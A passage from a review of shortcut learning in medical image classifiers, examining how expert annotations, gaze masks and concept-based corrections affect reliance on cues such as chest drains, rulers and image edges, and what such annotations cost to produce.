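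Calipers break Saab and colleagues' assumptions because sonographers place them on or beside the structure the network has to outline. The result is therefore compatible with their theory, but it means outlines can't be relied on to counter a cue that tends to appear next to the disease. The losses were modest compared with the failure of yes-or-no labels on collapsed lungs, although Lin and colleagues only removed the cue and didn't reverse its correlation with the label.

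In their other example, the shortcut is a pixel's distance from the image edge rather than a visible marker. Photographers usually center a skin lesion, so pixels near the edge of a training image are nearly always background. A convolutional network can recognize those pixels because it adds a border of zeros around the image so that it can process the edges like any other part. It can therefore lower its loss by treating everything close to the zeros as healthy skin.

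To test for this, Lin and colleagues cut ISIC images into quarters and kept one at random, which put many lesions at the edge. A network trained on the original, centered images often failed to outline these lesions, and its Dice score fell the farther a lesion was from the center. A network trained on the quarters performed about equally well wherever the lesion was. Random cropping during training therefore fixes the problem without extra annotations, but fewer than 15% of the papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 used it.

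Both examples involve networks that miss something, but segmentation networks can also mark something that isn't there. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) describes tests of networks that outline whatever object a user names. When researchers edited the image to remove the object, the networks often produced an outline anyway.

*BackSplit* (2025) attributes many false detections to masks that treat everything outside a lesion as a single class. It reduced them by dividing the background into several labeled classes and training the network to outline these along with the lesion. On a chest radiograph, one class could be the drain, which the network would have to learn to distinguish from the lung collapse beside it. Annotators would then have to outline the drains too.

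## Tests on images from other hospitals

In the study by Saab and colleagues, training on outlines greatly raised robust AUC for collapsed lungs, but the training and test images came from the same public collection. A hospital buying a classifier needs to know how it will perform on the hospital's own patients. A few teams have trained networks with and without expert marks and tested both on images from elsewhere. The marks often helped, but in most of these studies the two networks also differed in some other way, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

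### Boxes around nine chest findings

*Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared two networks developed on the same 34,501 chest radiographs. Two radiologists from a group of ten read each image with its written report, noted which of nine findings it showed and drew a box around each finding. A senior colleague settled disagreements about the boxes.

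One network, CheXNet, is a widely used design and learned only from yes-or-no labels. The other, CheXDet, learned from the boxes and produces its own boxes, each with a probability of disease. Its score for the whole image is the highest of these probabilities.

CheXNet and CheXDet performed almost equally well on 2,922 held-back images from the same source as their training images. When both trained on the same images, using at least 40% of the training set, none of the differences in AUC was significant. With all 28,673 training images, both had an AUC of 0.98 for enlarged hearts and 0.97 for collapsed lungs. For fractures, CheXNet had an AUC of 0.93 and CheXDet 0.96. Both performed about as well as three radiologists on a sample of 496 images.

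Luo and colleagues then tested the networks on two public collections. NIH-Google is the part of the NIH collection that radiologists relabeled for Google (the paper gives its size as 4,376 images in one place and 1,962 in another). They also used 24,536 images from PadChest. The table shows the AUC of each network, including a CheXDet trained on a random 20% of the training images and a CheXNet trained with 179,919 extra images from CheXpert.

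| Test set and finding | CheXNet | CheXNet with CheXpert | CheXDet, 20% of images | CheXDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-Google, nodule or mass | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| NIH-Google, collapsed lung | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| NIH-Google, fracture | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PadChest, enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| PadChest, pleural effusion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
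| PadChest, mass | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| PadChest, nodule | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| PadChest, pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| PadChest, collapsed lung | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| PadChest, tuberculosis | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PadChest, fracture | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PadChest, calcium in the aorta | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The largest gains were for fractures, where CheXNet performed close to chance on both collections. CheXDet was also significantly better for nodules, masses and pneumonia, and for collapsed lungs on NIH-Google. On PadChest, it had no significant advantage for enlarged hearts, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), collapsed lungs, tuberculosis or calcium in the aorta. The heart is large and always in the same place, and CheXNet already detected enlargement well in new images, so there was little for the boxes to correct.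 Nodules, masses and fractures are small and can appear in many places.

The version of CheXDet trained on only 5,763 images provides the best evidence that the boxes changed what the network learned. Its AUC for fractures was lower than the fully trained CheXNet's on the internal test (0.86 against 0.93) but higher on PadChest (0.74 against 0.55). A developer who chose between them on internal fracture results would have picked the model that detected fractures less well on PadChest. This version of CheXDet did significantly worse than CheXNet on three PadChest findings (enlarged hearts, effusions and aortic calcium), but the differences in AUC were no more than 0.03.

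It also detected masses in PadChest better than the CheXDet trained on five times as many images. More boxes shouldn't make a network worse, so chance differences between training runs may be affecting these scores. Luo and colleagues appear to have trained each version once, and their confidence intervals cover only the variation among test images. Small differences, such as 0.84 against 0.87 for collapsed lungs, might disappear if the networks were trained again.

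Adding the CheXpert images was no substitute for drawing boxes. On the internal test, it lowered CheXNet's AUC for masses, nodules, tuberculosis and aortic calcium, with the largest drop for nodules (from 0.87 to 0.79). CheXpert has no separate label for any of these four findings, and a program extracted its other labels from written reports. The result is a good reason not to add loosely labeled images, but more images labeled by radiologists might still have helped.

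### What else differed between the two networks

CheXNet and CheXDet differ in design and in the size of the images they received. CheXNet received images of 512 by 512 pixels and CheXDet received images of 768 by 768, which have 2.25 times as many pixels. Higher resolution should help most with small findings, and those improved the most. But it should also have helped on the internal test, where CheXDet had no clear advantage for nodules or masses. Training CheXDet's image-processing layers on yes-or-no labels at the higher resolution could separate the effect of resolution from that of the expert annotations.

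Luo and colleagues also didn't compare patients with and without a known cue. They inferred from CheXNet's poor external results and its attribution maps that it took shortcuts. They drew boxes around the most strongly highlighted areas of these Grad-CAM maps and counted a box as correct if its intersection over union with a radiologist's box was above 0.5. CheXNet scored 0.04 out of 1 for locating collapsed lungs in NIH images, and CheXDet scored 0.55.

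These location scores are weak evidence of shortcuts. For enlarged hearts, CheXNet scored 0.08 and CheXDet 0.79 on the NIH images, yet both had an AUC of 0.91 for the same finding on PadChest. In the published examples, CheXNet's maps highlighted only one side of the heart, which counts as a failure to locate the finding even though the network was still using part of the heart.

CheXDet's AUC for fractures fell from 0.96 on the internal test to 0.67 and 0.78 on the external tests. Luo and colleagues accept that it probably took shortcuts too, though to a lesser degree. DeGrave and colleagues warned that an external test can miss a cue that both hospitals share. Chest drains are such a cue, so the results for collapsed lungs don't show whether the boxes made CheXDet rely less on drains.

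### Lung nodules with nearly the same network

A later study came closer to changing only the annotations. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Better performance of deep learning pulmonary nodule detection using chest radiography*, trained two versions of one network on the same 4,446 Korean radiographs, half of which showed lung nodules. Radiologists had confirmed the nodules on computed tomography (CT) scans and drawn boxes around them. The researchers then drew an ellipse inside each box to make a mask. One version learned from yes-or-no labels alone, and the other from both labels and masks. Both used images of the same size.

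The networks trained with and without masks both had an AUC of 0.96 on held-out images from the training collection. Training with masks raised AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 on 686 images from another Korean hospital, and from 0.83 to 0.86 on 183 images from Vietnam. The gain on the Vietnamese images could easily be chance, since the standard error of a single AUC on so few images is about 0.03. At the chosen cut-offs, the network trained with masks gave 12 false alarms on the 100 healthy Vietnamese images, compared with 29 for the network trained without them, but it missed 26 of the 83 nodules, compared with 20.

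These gains are much smaller than the 0.12 that Luo and colleagues found for nodules in PadChest, possibly because Kim and colleagues cropped every image to the area around the lungs before training. Cropping would have removed hospital tokens and other cues at the edges from both versions, leaving less for the masks to correct. The larger gain may also be partly due to the different designs and resolutions of CheXNet and CheXDet.

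Even here, the networks calculated their scores differently. The version without masks averages a grid of 256 values, while the version with masks takes the highest value from a finer grid. A nodule that affects four of 256 values has little influence on the average but can determine the maximum. Some of the 0.03 may therefore come from this difference. CheXDet also uses the highest score in the image, so the same doubt applies to its results on small findings.

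Accurate yes-or-no labels seem to have mattered more than masks. A network trained on NIH images, whose labels a program had extracted from reports, had an AUC of 0.71 at the second Korean hospital. Training on the Korean images with CT-confirmed labels, but no masks, raised this to 0.88. Part of that gain probably came from the Korean training images resembling the test images more closely than the NIH images did. On the Vietnamese images, the same change in training images and labels raised AUC only from 0.73 to 0.78.

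### Outlines and chest drains in Munich

In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) directly measured the effect of one known cue. They tested algorithms on 3,062 radiographs of patients lying on their backs, all from a university hospital in Munich. Of these, 677 showed one collapsed lung, 83 showed two and 2,302 showed none.

Drains were visible in 507 of the 677 images with a collapsed lung on one side and in 293 of the 2,302 without a collapsed lung. A program that detected only drains would therefore have a respectable AUC of 0.81 on these images without recognizing any collapsed lungs.

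The team, which included employees of the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers, compared three successive prototypes. Algorithm 0 learned from yes-or-no labels. Algorithm 1 also learned from outlines of the collapse, which were available for 47% of its positive training images. Algorithm 2 had outlines for all of them. Two supervised fourth-year medical students and several radiology experts drew the outlines for the Munich training images, and expert radiologists checked them.

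The table gives AUC for collapses on one side. Every row uses the same comparison group, the 2,302 images without a collapse.

| Images with a collapsed lung | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The gap between patients with and without drains shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. The size of the collapses doesn't explain this gap well, because the collapse was less than 1 cm wide in 40% of patients with drains and 41% of those without, and the largest collapses were slightly more common in patients without drains.

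The hardest test compares images of collapsed lungs without drains to images of drains without a collapse, as in Saab and colleagues' robust AUC. Algorithm 1 did no better than chance on this test, whatever the size of the collapse. Algorithm 2 did significantly better when the collapse was wider than 1 cm.

The improvement can't be attributed to the outlines alone, because the training data also changed. Algorithm 1 learned from 112,120 images in the NIH collection, while Algorithm 2 learned from 75,067 images, 58% of them from various clinical sites. Algorithm 2 also had more reliable labels, because the team discarded every positive image whose label came only from a program that read the report. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that more reliable labels alone could make a large difference. An established algorithm trained without outlines reached 0.778 on the Munich images, and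 Algorithm 1 did not beat it, even though about half of its positive images had been outlined.

Algorithm 2's test wasn't truly external either, because 3.38% of its training images came from the Munich hospital. Rueckel and colleagues consider this share too small to matter much. But the hospital had set aside about 766 images with collapsed lungs for training, apart from any with collapses too small to outline. If Algorithm 2 used most of them, they made up nearly a fifth of its 3,993 positive images. The Munich training images also included some with drains but no collapsed lung. Even without outlines, these would have taught the network that a drain doesn't always mean a collapse.

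Algorithm 2 still detected collapses less than 1 cm wide better when there was a drain. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that its training data had too few small collapses, because annotators could outline only those that were large enough. Requiring an outline for every positive image therefore removed some of the cases most needed for training. For larger collapses, the influence of drains was no longer statistically significant. However, among test images without a drain, only 46 showed collapses between 1 and 2 cm and 55 showed larger ones, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

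The team hopes that outlining the disease also suppresses cues nobody has noticed. But they measured the effect of outlining only on drains, and all the drains were types used in one hospital.

### Masks made from radiologists' gaze

Drawing outlines takes time, so some researchers record where radiologists look instead. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of five radiologists and three residents as they repeatedly read the same 80 chest radiographs. A program darkened the parts of each image that the reader had not looked at. The team trained networks on these masked images, then froze all but the final layer and continued training on the original images. Images from new patients do not need to be masked.

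The team trained seven network designs ten times each and tested them, without retraining, on two outside collections. On the larger one, with 6,054 studies, average AUC for telling normal from abnormal images rose from 0.688 to 0.730 when the masks came from all eight readers. Masks from three or five readers raised it by about 0.02, and masks from a single reader did not raise it. On the other collection, no panel's masks made a significant difference, and masks from a single reader lowered the average from 0.674 to 0.660.

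Masks from one reader may remove too much of the image. Each mask kept only about a fifth of it, while pooling all eight readers made 45% available across the training images. Parmar and colleagues had a similar problem with tight outlines of collapsed lungs, and widening the outlines restored the lost performance. Internal results were again a poor guide to performance on outside images, as the radiologist whose gaze improved the internal F1 score most ranked last of the eight on both outside collections.

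The gain from all eight readers may not come from the gaze, because the networks trained with masks adjusted every layer, while those trained without gaze adjusted only their final layer. Training more layers can't be the whole explanation, since the single-reader networks also adjusted every layer and gained nothing. But those networks had about 700 masked images each, while the eight-reader networks had 5,685, so the gain could come from training every layer on more images. A fair comparison would train every layer on the same number of masked copies, with the masks placed at random.

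*Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification* (2026) reports an even smaller effect for CT scans. The researchers used organ masks to restrict a network's attention. On an outside collection of chest scans, its AUC matched that of the unrestricted network, and its F1 was slightly higher. The masks covered only four groups of organs in the chest, so they gave much less precise information than an outline of the disease.

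Other teams have tested annotation-trained models more widely. *A deep-learning-based framework for identifying and localizing multiple abnormalities and assessing cardiomegaly* describes a network that learned to locate 14 chest abnormalities from annotated radiographs. The researchers tested it at several centers and on newly arriving patients, and compared it with radiologists. Such tests help a hospital decide whether to adopt a model, but measuring what the annotations contributed also requires comparing the model with a similar one trained without them.

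### Melanoma classifiers trained on dermatologists' reasons

There appears to be no published test of CDEP or RRR on skin images from clinics that supplied no training images. Maron and colleagues tested a different correction at two German clinics, removing the skin around the lesion.

The closest external test of expert annotations on skin images is in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). For this study, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images from the HAM collection with the features that distinguish melanomas from moles. The classifier learned to report these features and their locations as reasons for its diagnosis.

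This first version trained only on annotated images, which limited how well it diagnosed new ones. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), the group added an output layer trained on both annotated and unannotated images, then compared the new model with ResNet50, a standard network that learned no explanations. The figures are balanced accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

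| Test images | ResNet50, % | Network trained on explanations, % |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 83.6 (79.3–87.7) | 86.5 (83.2–90.0) |
| External | 77.1 (71.8–82.3) | 76.9 (71.6–82.1) |

The small internal advantage disappeared on the external images. Luo and colleagues found the reverse with fractures, where boxes helped mainly outside the training hospital. The external result here is imprecise, with intervals of about five percentage points in each direction, so the annotations could have raised or lowered accuracy by a few points undetected.

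## Clinicians reviewing and correcting a model's explanations

The dermatologists who annotated images for Chanda and colleagues finished before anyone trained the classifier, so they could not base their marks on its mistakes. In a review loop, a person inspects what a trained model relies on, and developers use that person's objections to change the model. A clinician in this role might notice a cue that nobody had thought to mark. But the reviewer has often been a researcher or a computer program, and when clinicians have taken part in studies, they have mostly judged explanations without being able to correct the model.

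### One pass through the loop

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies a mole as benign, but its attribution map highlights a ruler beside the mole. A clinician reviews the photograph, prediction and map together and outlines the ruler as irrelevant. The developers store the outline as a mask and continue training the network with an explanation penalty, which discourages it from relying on the masked area, or they add copies of the photograph without the ruler to the training data. Some methods instead edit the network's internal calculations without further training. The developers then test the network on images with and without rulers and show the clinician new maps, since the network may have switched to another cue.

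Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, consider reviewing one attribution map at a time too slow to be practical. They use a program to group images for which the network has similar attributions. A small group far from the rest may share a cue, such as a colored patch, and the reviewer can judge it from a few examples. They also examine individual parts of the network by collecting the images in which each part contributed most to the prediction. The paper doesn't mention a clinician, so the reviewers were probably the researchers.

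Both searches found the colored patches in the ISIC archive, but only the second found a cue in children's hand radiographs. Radiographers place a lead letter L beside the hand to mark the side. Because the images show all hands at a similar size, the letter looks larger beside a young child's hand, and a network can estimate age from it. A radiologist's opinion on this cue would have been useful. The letter works like a scale bar, and a hand's true size is related to the child's age, though it could mislead when a child is unusually small.

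*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to chest radiographs, images of the digestive tract and electrical recordings of the heart. Grouping images by their attribution maps revealed black circles around skin lesions but scattered the images with rulers, probably because rulers appear in different places. Grouping by attributions in a hidden layer brought the ruler images together.

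Two cues the researchers had inserted, a timestamp and a burst of noise, did not stand out clearly as outliers. A network may use a dominant cue so often that it looks like normal behavior, so the researchers suggest examining the network's typical strategies as well as its unusual ones. An outlier can also be a genuine but rare sign of disease. The researchers therefore recommend that developers and medical experts review the results together.

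### Finding and suppressing a concept direction

Once reviewers have found some images with a cue, developers can look for its effect inside the network. A hidden layer converts each image into a list of activations. Developers train a linear classifier to separate the lists for images with the cue from the lists for images without it. The classifier's weights define a *concept direction*.

Suppose the layer has only two numbers and the direction for colored patches is h = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. An image with activations a = (5, 5) then has a patch score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If images without patches have an average score of 2, the developers can suppress the patch by subtracting enough of h to bring the score down to 2:

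a′ = a − 5h = (5, 5) − (3, 4) = (2, 1)

The remaining layers receive (2, 1), whose patch score is typical of an image without a patch. This method, P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation), makes the change every time the network classifies an image. During further training, a related method, a-ClArC, raises every image's patch score to the average for images with patches, so the score no longer helps to separate the diagnoses.

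Both methods need only a label for whether each image contains the cue, not an outline of it, so they could be used for cues that annotators can't outline. In 2025, Pahde and colleagues created one such cue by brightening some radiographs of enlarged hearts. They report that their corrections made networks more robust across the medical datasets they tested.

The patch score can also reduce the work of labeling. A program ranks all the images by score, a person checks those at the top and corrects the labels, and the program recalculates the direction. This process found rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest radiographs that the existing labels had missed. Only the model's later layers could detect pacemakers.

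Developers can also trace the score back to the pixels to make a mask for RRR or CDEP. For the black circles the researchers had added to skin images, these masks matched the true area poorly because the attributions were mostly on the circle's edge. Incomplete masks may not matter much for a penalty, since in experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, marking half of each square worked almost as well as marking all of it.

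Suppressing a direction can also remove real signs of disease. If an irregular border raised the second activation in the example, it would also raise the patch score, and P-ClArC would remove part of its effect. A newer version limits this by correcting only images that meet a condition, such as a high score for the cue.

The linear classifier may also find the wrong direction. Suppose a patch adds 2 to the first activation and nothing to the second, while random variation in lighting changes both by the same amount. Subtracting the second activation from the first detects patches best because it cancels the variation, and this gives the direction (1, −1). But the patch moves activations in the direction (1, 0). Removing everything along (1, −1) would turn the patch's contribution of (2, 0) into (1, 1), which the network could still use. Pahde and colleagues therefore distinguish between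 the direction that best detects a cue and the one that best describes its effect.

### Corrected maps and corrected predictions

Pahde and colleagues (2023) compared these methods with RRR and CDEP on 25,331 ISIC images. The two cues were the real colored patches and the text "Clever Hans", which the researchers inserted into 10% of the melanoma training images. They retrained only the last layers of each network, then added patches or text to the test images. The table gives accuracy on these altered images, in percent.

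| Correction | Patch, VGG-16 | Patch, ResNet-18 | Patch, EfficientNet | Text, VGG-16 | Text, ResNet-18 | Text, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 76.8 | 80.1 | 19.1 | 35.6 | 30.2 |
| RRR | 74.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 32.4 | 75.7 | 65.9 |
| CDEP | 72.3 | 77.5 | not tested | 18.9 | 59.4 | not tested |
| P-ClArC | 73.0 | 75.9 | 80.4 | 19.1 | 34.4 | 29.8 |
| a-ClArC | 73.1 | 76.2 | 80.1 | 21.0 | 45.3 | 79.4 |

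The corrections made little difference with real patches. Adding patches lowered the uncorrected VGG-16's accuracy from 80.1% to 71.5%, and the best correction recovered about a third of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may be unrecoverable because pasted patches can cover part of the lesion. With the inserted text, some corrections more than doubled accuracy, so a method's success on an artificial cue poorly predicts how much it will help with a real one. P-ClArC, which suppresses the concept direction without retraining, barely changed accuracy on images with the text.

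RRR did better here than in several earlier experiments, perhaps because the researchers had modified it to keep training stable. Their version measures how closely the pattern of gradients matches the mask, regardless of how large the gradients are.

The results also show that a reviewer who checks only the maps could reject a correction that worked and approve one that failed. After a-ClArC, EfficientNet's accuracy on images with the text rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the text's share of the attribution also rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. After RRR, the text's share in VGG-16 fell from 76.3% to 12.0%, but the network still classified only 32.4% of the images correctly.

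The team also ran the loop three times with VGG-16, using RRR to penalize pen marks, then patches, then rulers, while keeping the earlier penalties. Over the three rounds, the rulers' share of the attribution fell from 24.2% to 8.5% and the patches' share from 45.5% to 15.7%. Accuracy on images with added rulers rose from 68.7% to 71.8%, while accuracy on the original images stayed at about 80%. The researchers found no new cues replacing the penalized ones, but they caution that this could happen if more of the network were retrained.

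On the hand radiographs, adding L markers to the test images reduced accuracy to between 62% and 74%, depending on the network. The best correction for each network raised accuracy by 0.7 to 7.8 percentage points.

### One rule for the whole collection

A reviewer can also name a cue once instead of marking it on every image. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) calculated directions for 17 concepts, using 70 images with each concept and 70 without it. Twelve were clinical features, such as irregular streaks, from a collection with expert annotations. The other five were dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hair and air pockets. The researchers found these five by grouping attribution maps and naming the groups by hand.

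Their network scores each image on all 17 concepts, and a small second network makes the diagnosis from those scores alone. The reviewer's feedback is a row of 17 ones and zeros, with a one for each concept the network should ignore. Training then applies RRR to the concept scores instead of the pixels. If the feedback marks rulers as a concept to ignore, training penalizes the network when a small change in the ruler score would change the diagnosis. The researchers wrote the rules for the experiments and don't describe involving a clinician.

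They tested the method on real artifacts in five deliberately biased sets of ISIC images, 3,576 images in total. Each set had equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions. In each set, every training image of one diagnosis had the same artifact, but the test images did not follow this pattern. The table gives accuracy for both diagnoses combined, averaged over five runs.

| Artifact and the diagnosis it accompanied in training | Ordinary network, % | Network with the rule, % |
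|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9 | 83.2 |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1 | 75.9 |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Hair, benign | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6 | 62.2 |

The rule helped considerably with dark corners and hair. The gain for rulers could be chance, because results varied by more than six percentage points between runs. In the dark-corner set, the network recognized 85.0% of melanomas with the rule, up from 23.5% without it. But the overall accuracies imply that it correctly classified about 81% of benign lesions, down from about 98%. The correction was still worthwhile, though less impressive than the melanoma figure suggests.

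A model that used concept scores without a rule scored 59.4% on the dark-corner set, no better than the ordinary network. A simpler edit to the diagnosis layer, without a penalty, reached only about 55%. The penalty evidently accounted for much of the improvement.

The concept names may be misleading in the corrected network, which Yan and colleagues say bases its diagnosis on meaningful clinical concepts. The directions for the five artifacts classified every held-out example correctly, but those for the clinical features were right only 62.5% to 77.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A doctor who read that the network had diagnosed melanoma from "irregular streaks" would be relying on a score that is wrong more than a third of the time. The scores can also overlap. If a dark corner raised the score for some kind of pigment, the network could still use the corner indirectly without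 breaking the rule against it.

People can name a concept without marking where it appears in an image, so the team also tried a rule against using dark skin as a cue. They trained a network on one collection of clinical photographs and tested it on another. For patients with the darkest skin, AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.60, a gain about as large as the variation between runs.

### Simulated and non-expert reviewers

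A correction may work regardless of the reviewer's feedback, because the network received more training or more varied images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a control for this. A program generates altered versions of the training images, and a reviewer decides which to add to the training set. In most of the experiments, the reviewer is a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. In some, a person compares each original with its altered version and accepts or rejects the altered one.

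A program can also review explanations using a mask with a value of 1 where the real signs are and −1 everywhere else. The program multiplies the size of the change at each pixel by the mask's value and adds up the results. If an alteration changes the lesion by 6 units in total and a sticker by 10, the sum is −4, so most of the change was in the wrong place.

The control is a reviewer that accepts or rejects images at random. If the network improves just as much with random decisions, the real reviewer's knowledge didn't help. Friedrich and colleagues used misplaced masks for a similar purpose and found that CDEP improved almost as much with them as with correct masks on digits. *Reveal to Revise* doesn't report such a comparison, so some of its small gains with patches might not depend on marking the right areas.

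Some kinds of feedback need little medical knowledge. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a classifier that compares new images with prototypes, which are typical image regions it has learned from the training data. Non-experts help ensure that these prototypes come from the lesion, not the surrounding skin. According to the review, the classifier diagnosed better than models without such explanations. Almost anyone can see that a sticker isn't part of a mole, so a clinician's time may be better spent on unusual patterns that could be artifacts or rare signs of disease.

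### What clinicians do with explanations

The 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues provides much more evidence about clinicians, although they could not correct the model. Fourteen dermatologists annotated its training and test images. One marked all 3,611, and the others marked between 200 and 300 lesions each, so each lesion had annotations from at least two dermatologists. The dermatologists knew the correct diagnosis, chose the features that supported it from a fixed list, and outlined where each feature appeared.

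The classifier predicts these features and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. Its training loss has one term for naming the features correctly and another, with ten times the weight, for locating them. The location term for each image is

1 − (1/C) Σ_c 2A_cH_c / (A_c + H_c)

C is the number of features, A_c is the Grad-CAM map for feature c, and H_c is the dermatologists' mask for it. The fraction is the Dice score for the map and the mask. When a feature is absent, H_c is zero, so the fraction is zero whatever the map highlights. The formula as printed therefore can't discourage the network from highlighting areas for absent features. The small constant that programmers often add to Dice scores would fix this.

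This classifier had a balanced accuracy of 81% on held-out images, compared with 80% for one trained without annotations, a difference well within chance. The attribution maps changed much more. Average attribution was 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the classifier trained without annotations. The Dice score for overlap between its maps and the regions other clinicians had marked was 0.48, up from 0.39.

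Chanda and colleagues conclude that shortcuts barely affect their classifier. The saliency maps are weak evidence for this, because the training loss rewarded maps that matched dermatologists' outlines of features in the lesion. In experiments by Viviano and colleagues, GradMask also improved the maps but did not produce a usable pneumonia classifier. A test on images where a pen mark or ruler pointed to the wrong diagnosis would have been more convincing.

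The reader study had 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists, in 14 groups that each diagnosed a different set of lesions. Participants diagnosed their set first without help, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and then with its explanation as well, with at least two weeks between rounds. Seven joined in the second round, so the comparison between the first two rounds covers only 109 clinicians. Average balanced accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the classifier's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added, though the last increase could easily be chance. The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the classifier by about 18%. Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so practice may account for some of these changes.

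Clinicians agreed with 63.0% of a model's wrong diagnoses before seeing explanations and 67.9% afterwards. The increase could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points), but there is no sign that explanations helped clinicians notice errors, which would have lowered agreement. A review loop depends on this, because clinicians who can't tell from an explanation that a diagnosis is wrong may not be able to supply useful corrections.

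The study also shows how a model can learn one expert's labeling habit. An annotator had labeled most of the benign moles "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that resembles a melanoma. This became the classifier's most common explanation for benign diagnoses, and many of the participating clinicians disagreed with it. Several dermatologists could have caught the problem by reviewing the trained classifier before the reader study, and the developers could then have changed the labels and retrained the classifier.

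Chanda and colleagues found a clearer benefit in their 2025 eye-tracking study. Explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points compared with seeing the classifier's diagnosis alone. The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. But the study used only 16 images, so the size of the benefit may depend heavily on which lesions it included.

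*Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays* (2020) describes a review by one practicing radiologist in the UK's National Health Service. The paper reports 30 radiographs, but its breakdown by disease adds up to 20. The radiologist made a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, then rated how useful each explanation was. These ratings don't show whether the explanations accurately reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. A map that highlights a cloudy area of lung could help a radiologist even if the model had based its diagnosis on a marker in the corner of the image.

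## Why expert annotations are scarce

In tests by Saab and colleagues, training on outlines made networks rely much less on chest drains, but the largest public collections of chest radiographs contain almost no outlines. This shortage is usually attributed to cost, of which drawing the outlines is probably a small part. Some obstacles would remain even if annotators worked for free.

### The price of drawing

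Saab and colleagues estimate the cost of annotation by counting mouse clicks, assuming that each click takes one second and that a clinician earns $100 an hour. A yes-or-no label takes one click, a box two and an outline 45. The table applies these figures to 10,000 images that each show one abnormality. The last column is the published estimate, and the rest follows from the same assumptions.

| Annotation | Clicks per image | Hours in total | Total cost | Extra cost over yes-or-no labels |
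|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | 1 | 2.8 | $280 | none |
| Box | 2 | 5.6 | $560 | $280 |
| Outline | 45 | 125 | $12,500 | $12,200 |

The number of clicks per outline is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Saab and colleagues cite the same source for a figure of around 100, which would raise the extra cost of outlines to $27,500. Even that seems affordable for a company developing a medical device. The 300 outlines that raised robust AUC by 0.20 in their smallest experiment would have cost only $375 at 45 clicks each.

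Outlines are uncommon because the clicks needed to draw them are not the main expense. The estimate only counts time after the clinician has found the abnormality. It leaves out the time spent examining each image, including the healthy ones. It also omits the costs of second readers, settling their disagreements, annotation software, and the patients the clinicians could have been treating instead.

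### What annotation projects have required

*VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the labor involved. It describes 18,000 chest radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi, on which seventeen radiologists drew boxes around 22 kinds of finding, using software the team had built for the purpose. Three radiologists independently read each of the 15,000 training images. The 3,000 test images also had three sets of marks each, which two radiologists with more experience then reviewed to settle any differences.

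That makes about 60,000 readings. At one minute each, they would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000 at the rate Saab and colleagues assume. Drawing boxes would account for very little of that time. Only 4,394 of the training images were abnormal, so three readers drawing one box on each would have spent about seven hours. About 71% of the readings of training images were of healthy patients and produced no boxes.

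Nguyen and colleagues chose the images at random, so rare findings take a great many readings to collect. The 45,000 readings of training images yielded just 58 images with a collapsed lung. At that rate, finding 10,000 collapsed lungs would mean examining about 2.6 million radiographs. A later paper about the same project, *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022), reports 54,485 labeled studies, three times as many as the 2020 release.

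Annotators can use written reports to choose which images to examine. For *PadChest-GR*, Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) started with 4,000 abnormal studies from the Spanish PadChest collection and used the language model GPT-4 to split each report into sentences that described one finding each. Radiologists then only had to locate findings that a colleague had already described.

The annotation still took about 25,000 separate judgments for 3,099 abnormal studies. Two radiologists checked every study for problems such as poor image quality or an incomplete list of findings, and three senior radiologists re-examined the 989 studies on which the two disagreed. Two radiologists then reviewed each of the 7,037 remaining findings and drew boxes where they could.

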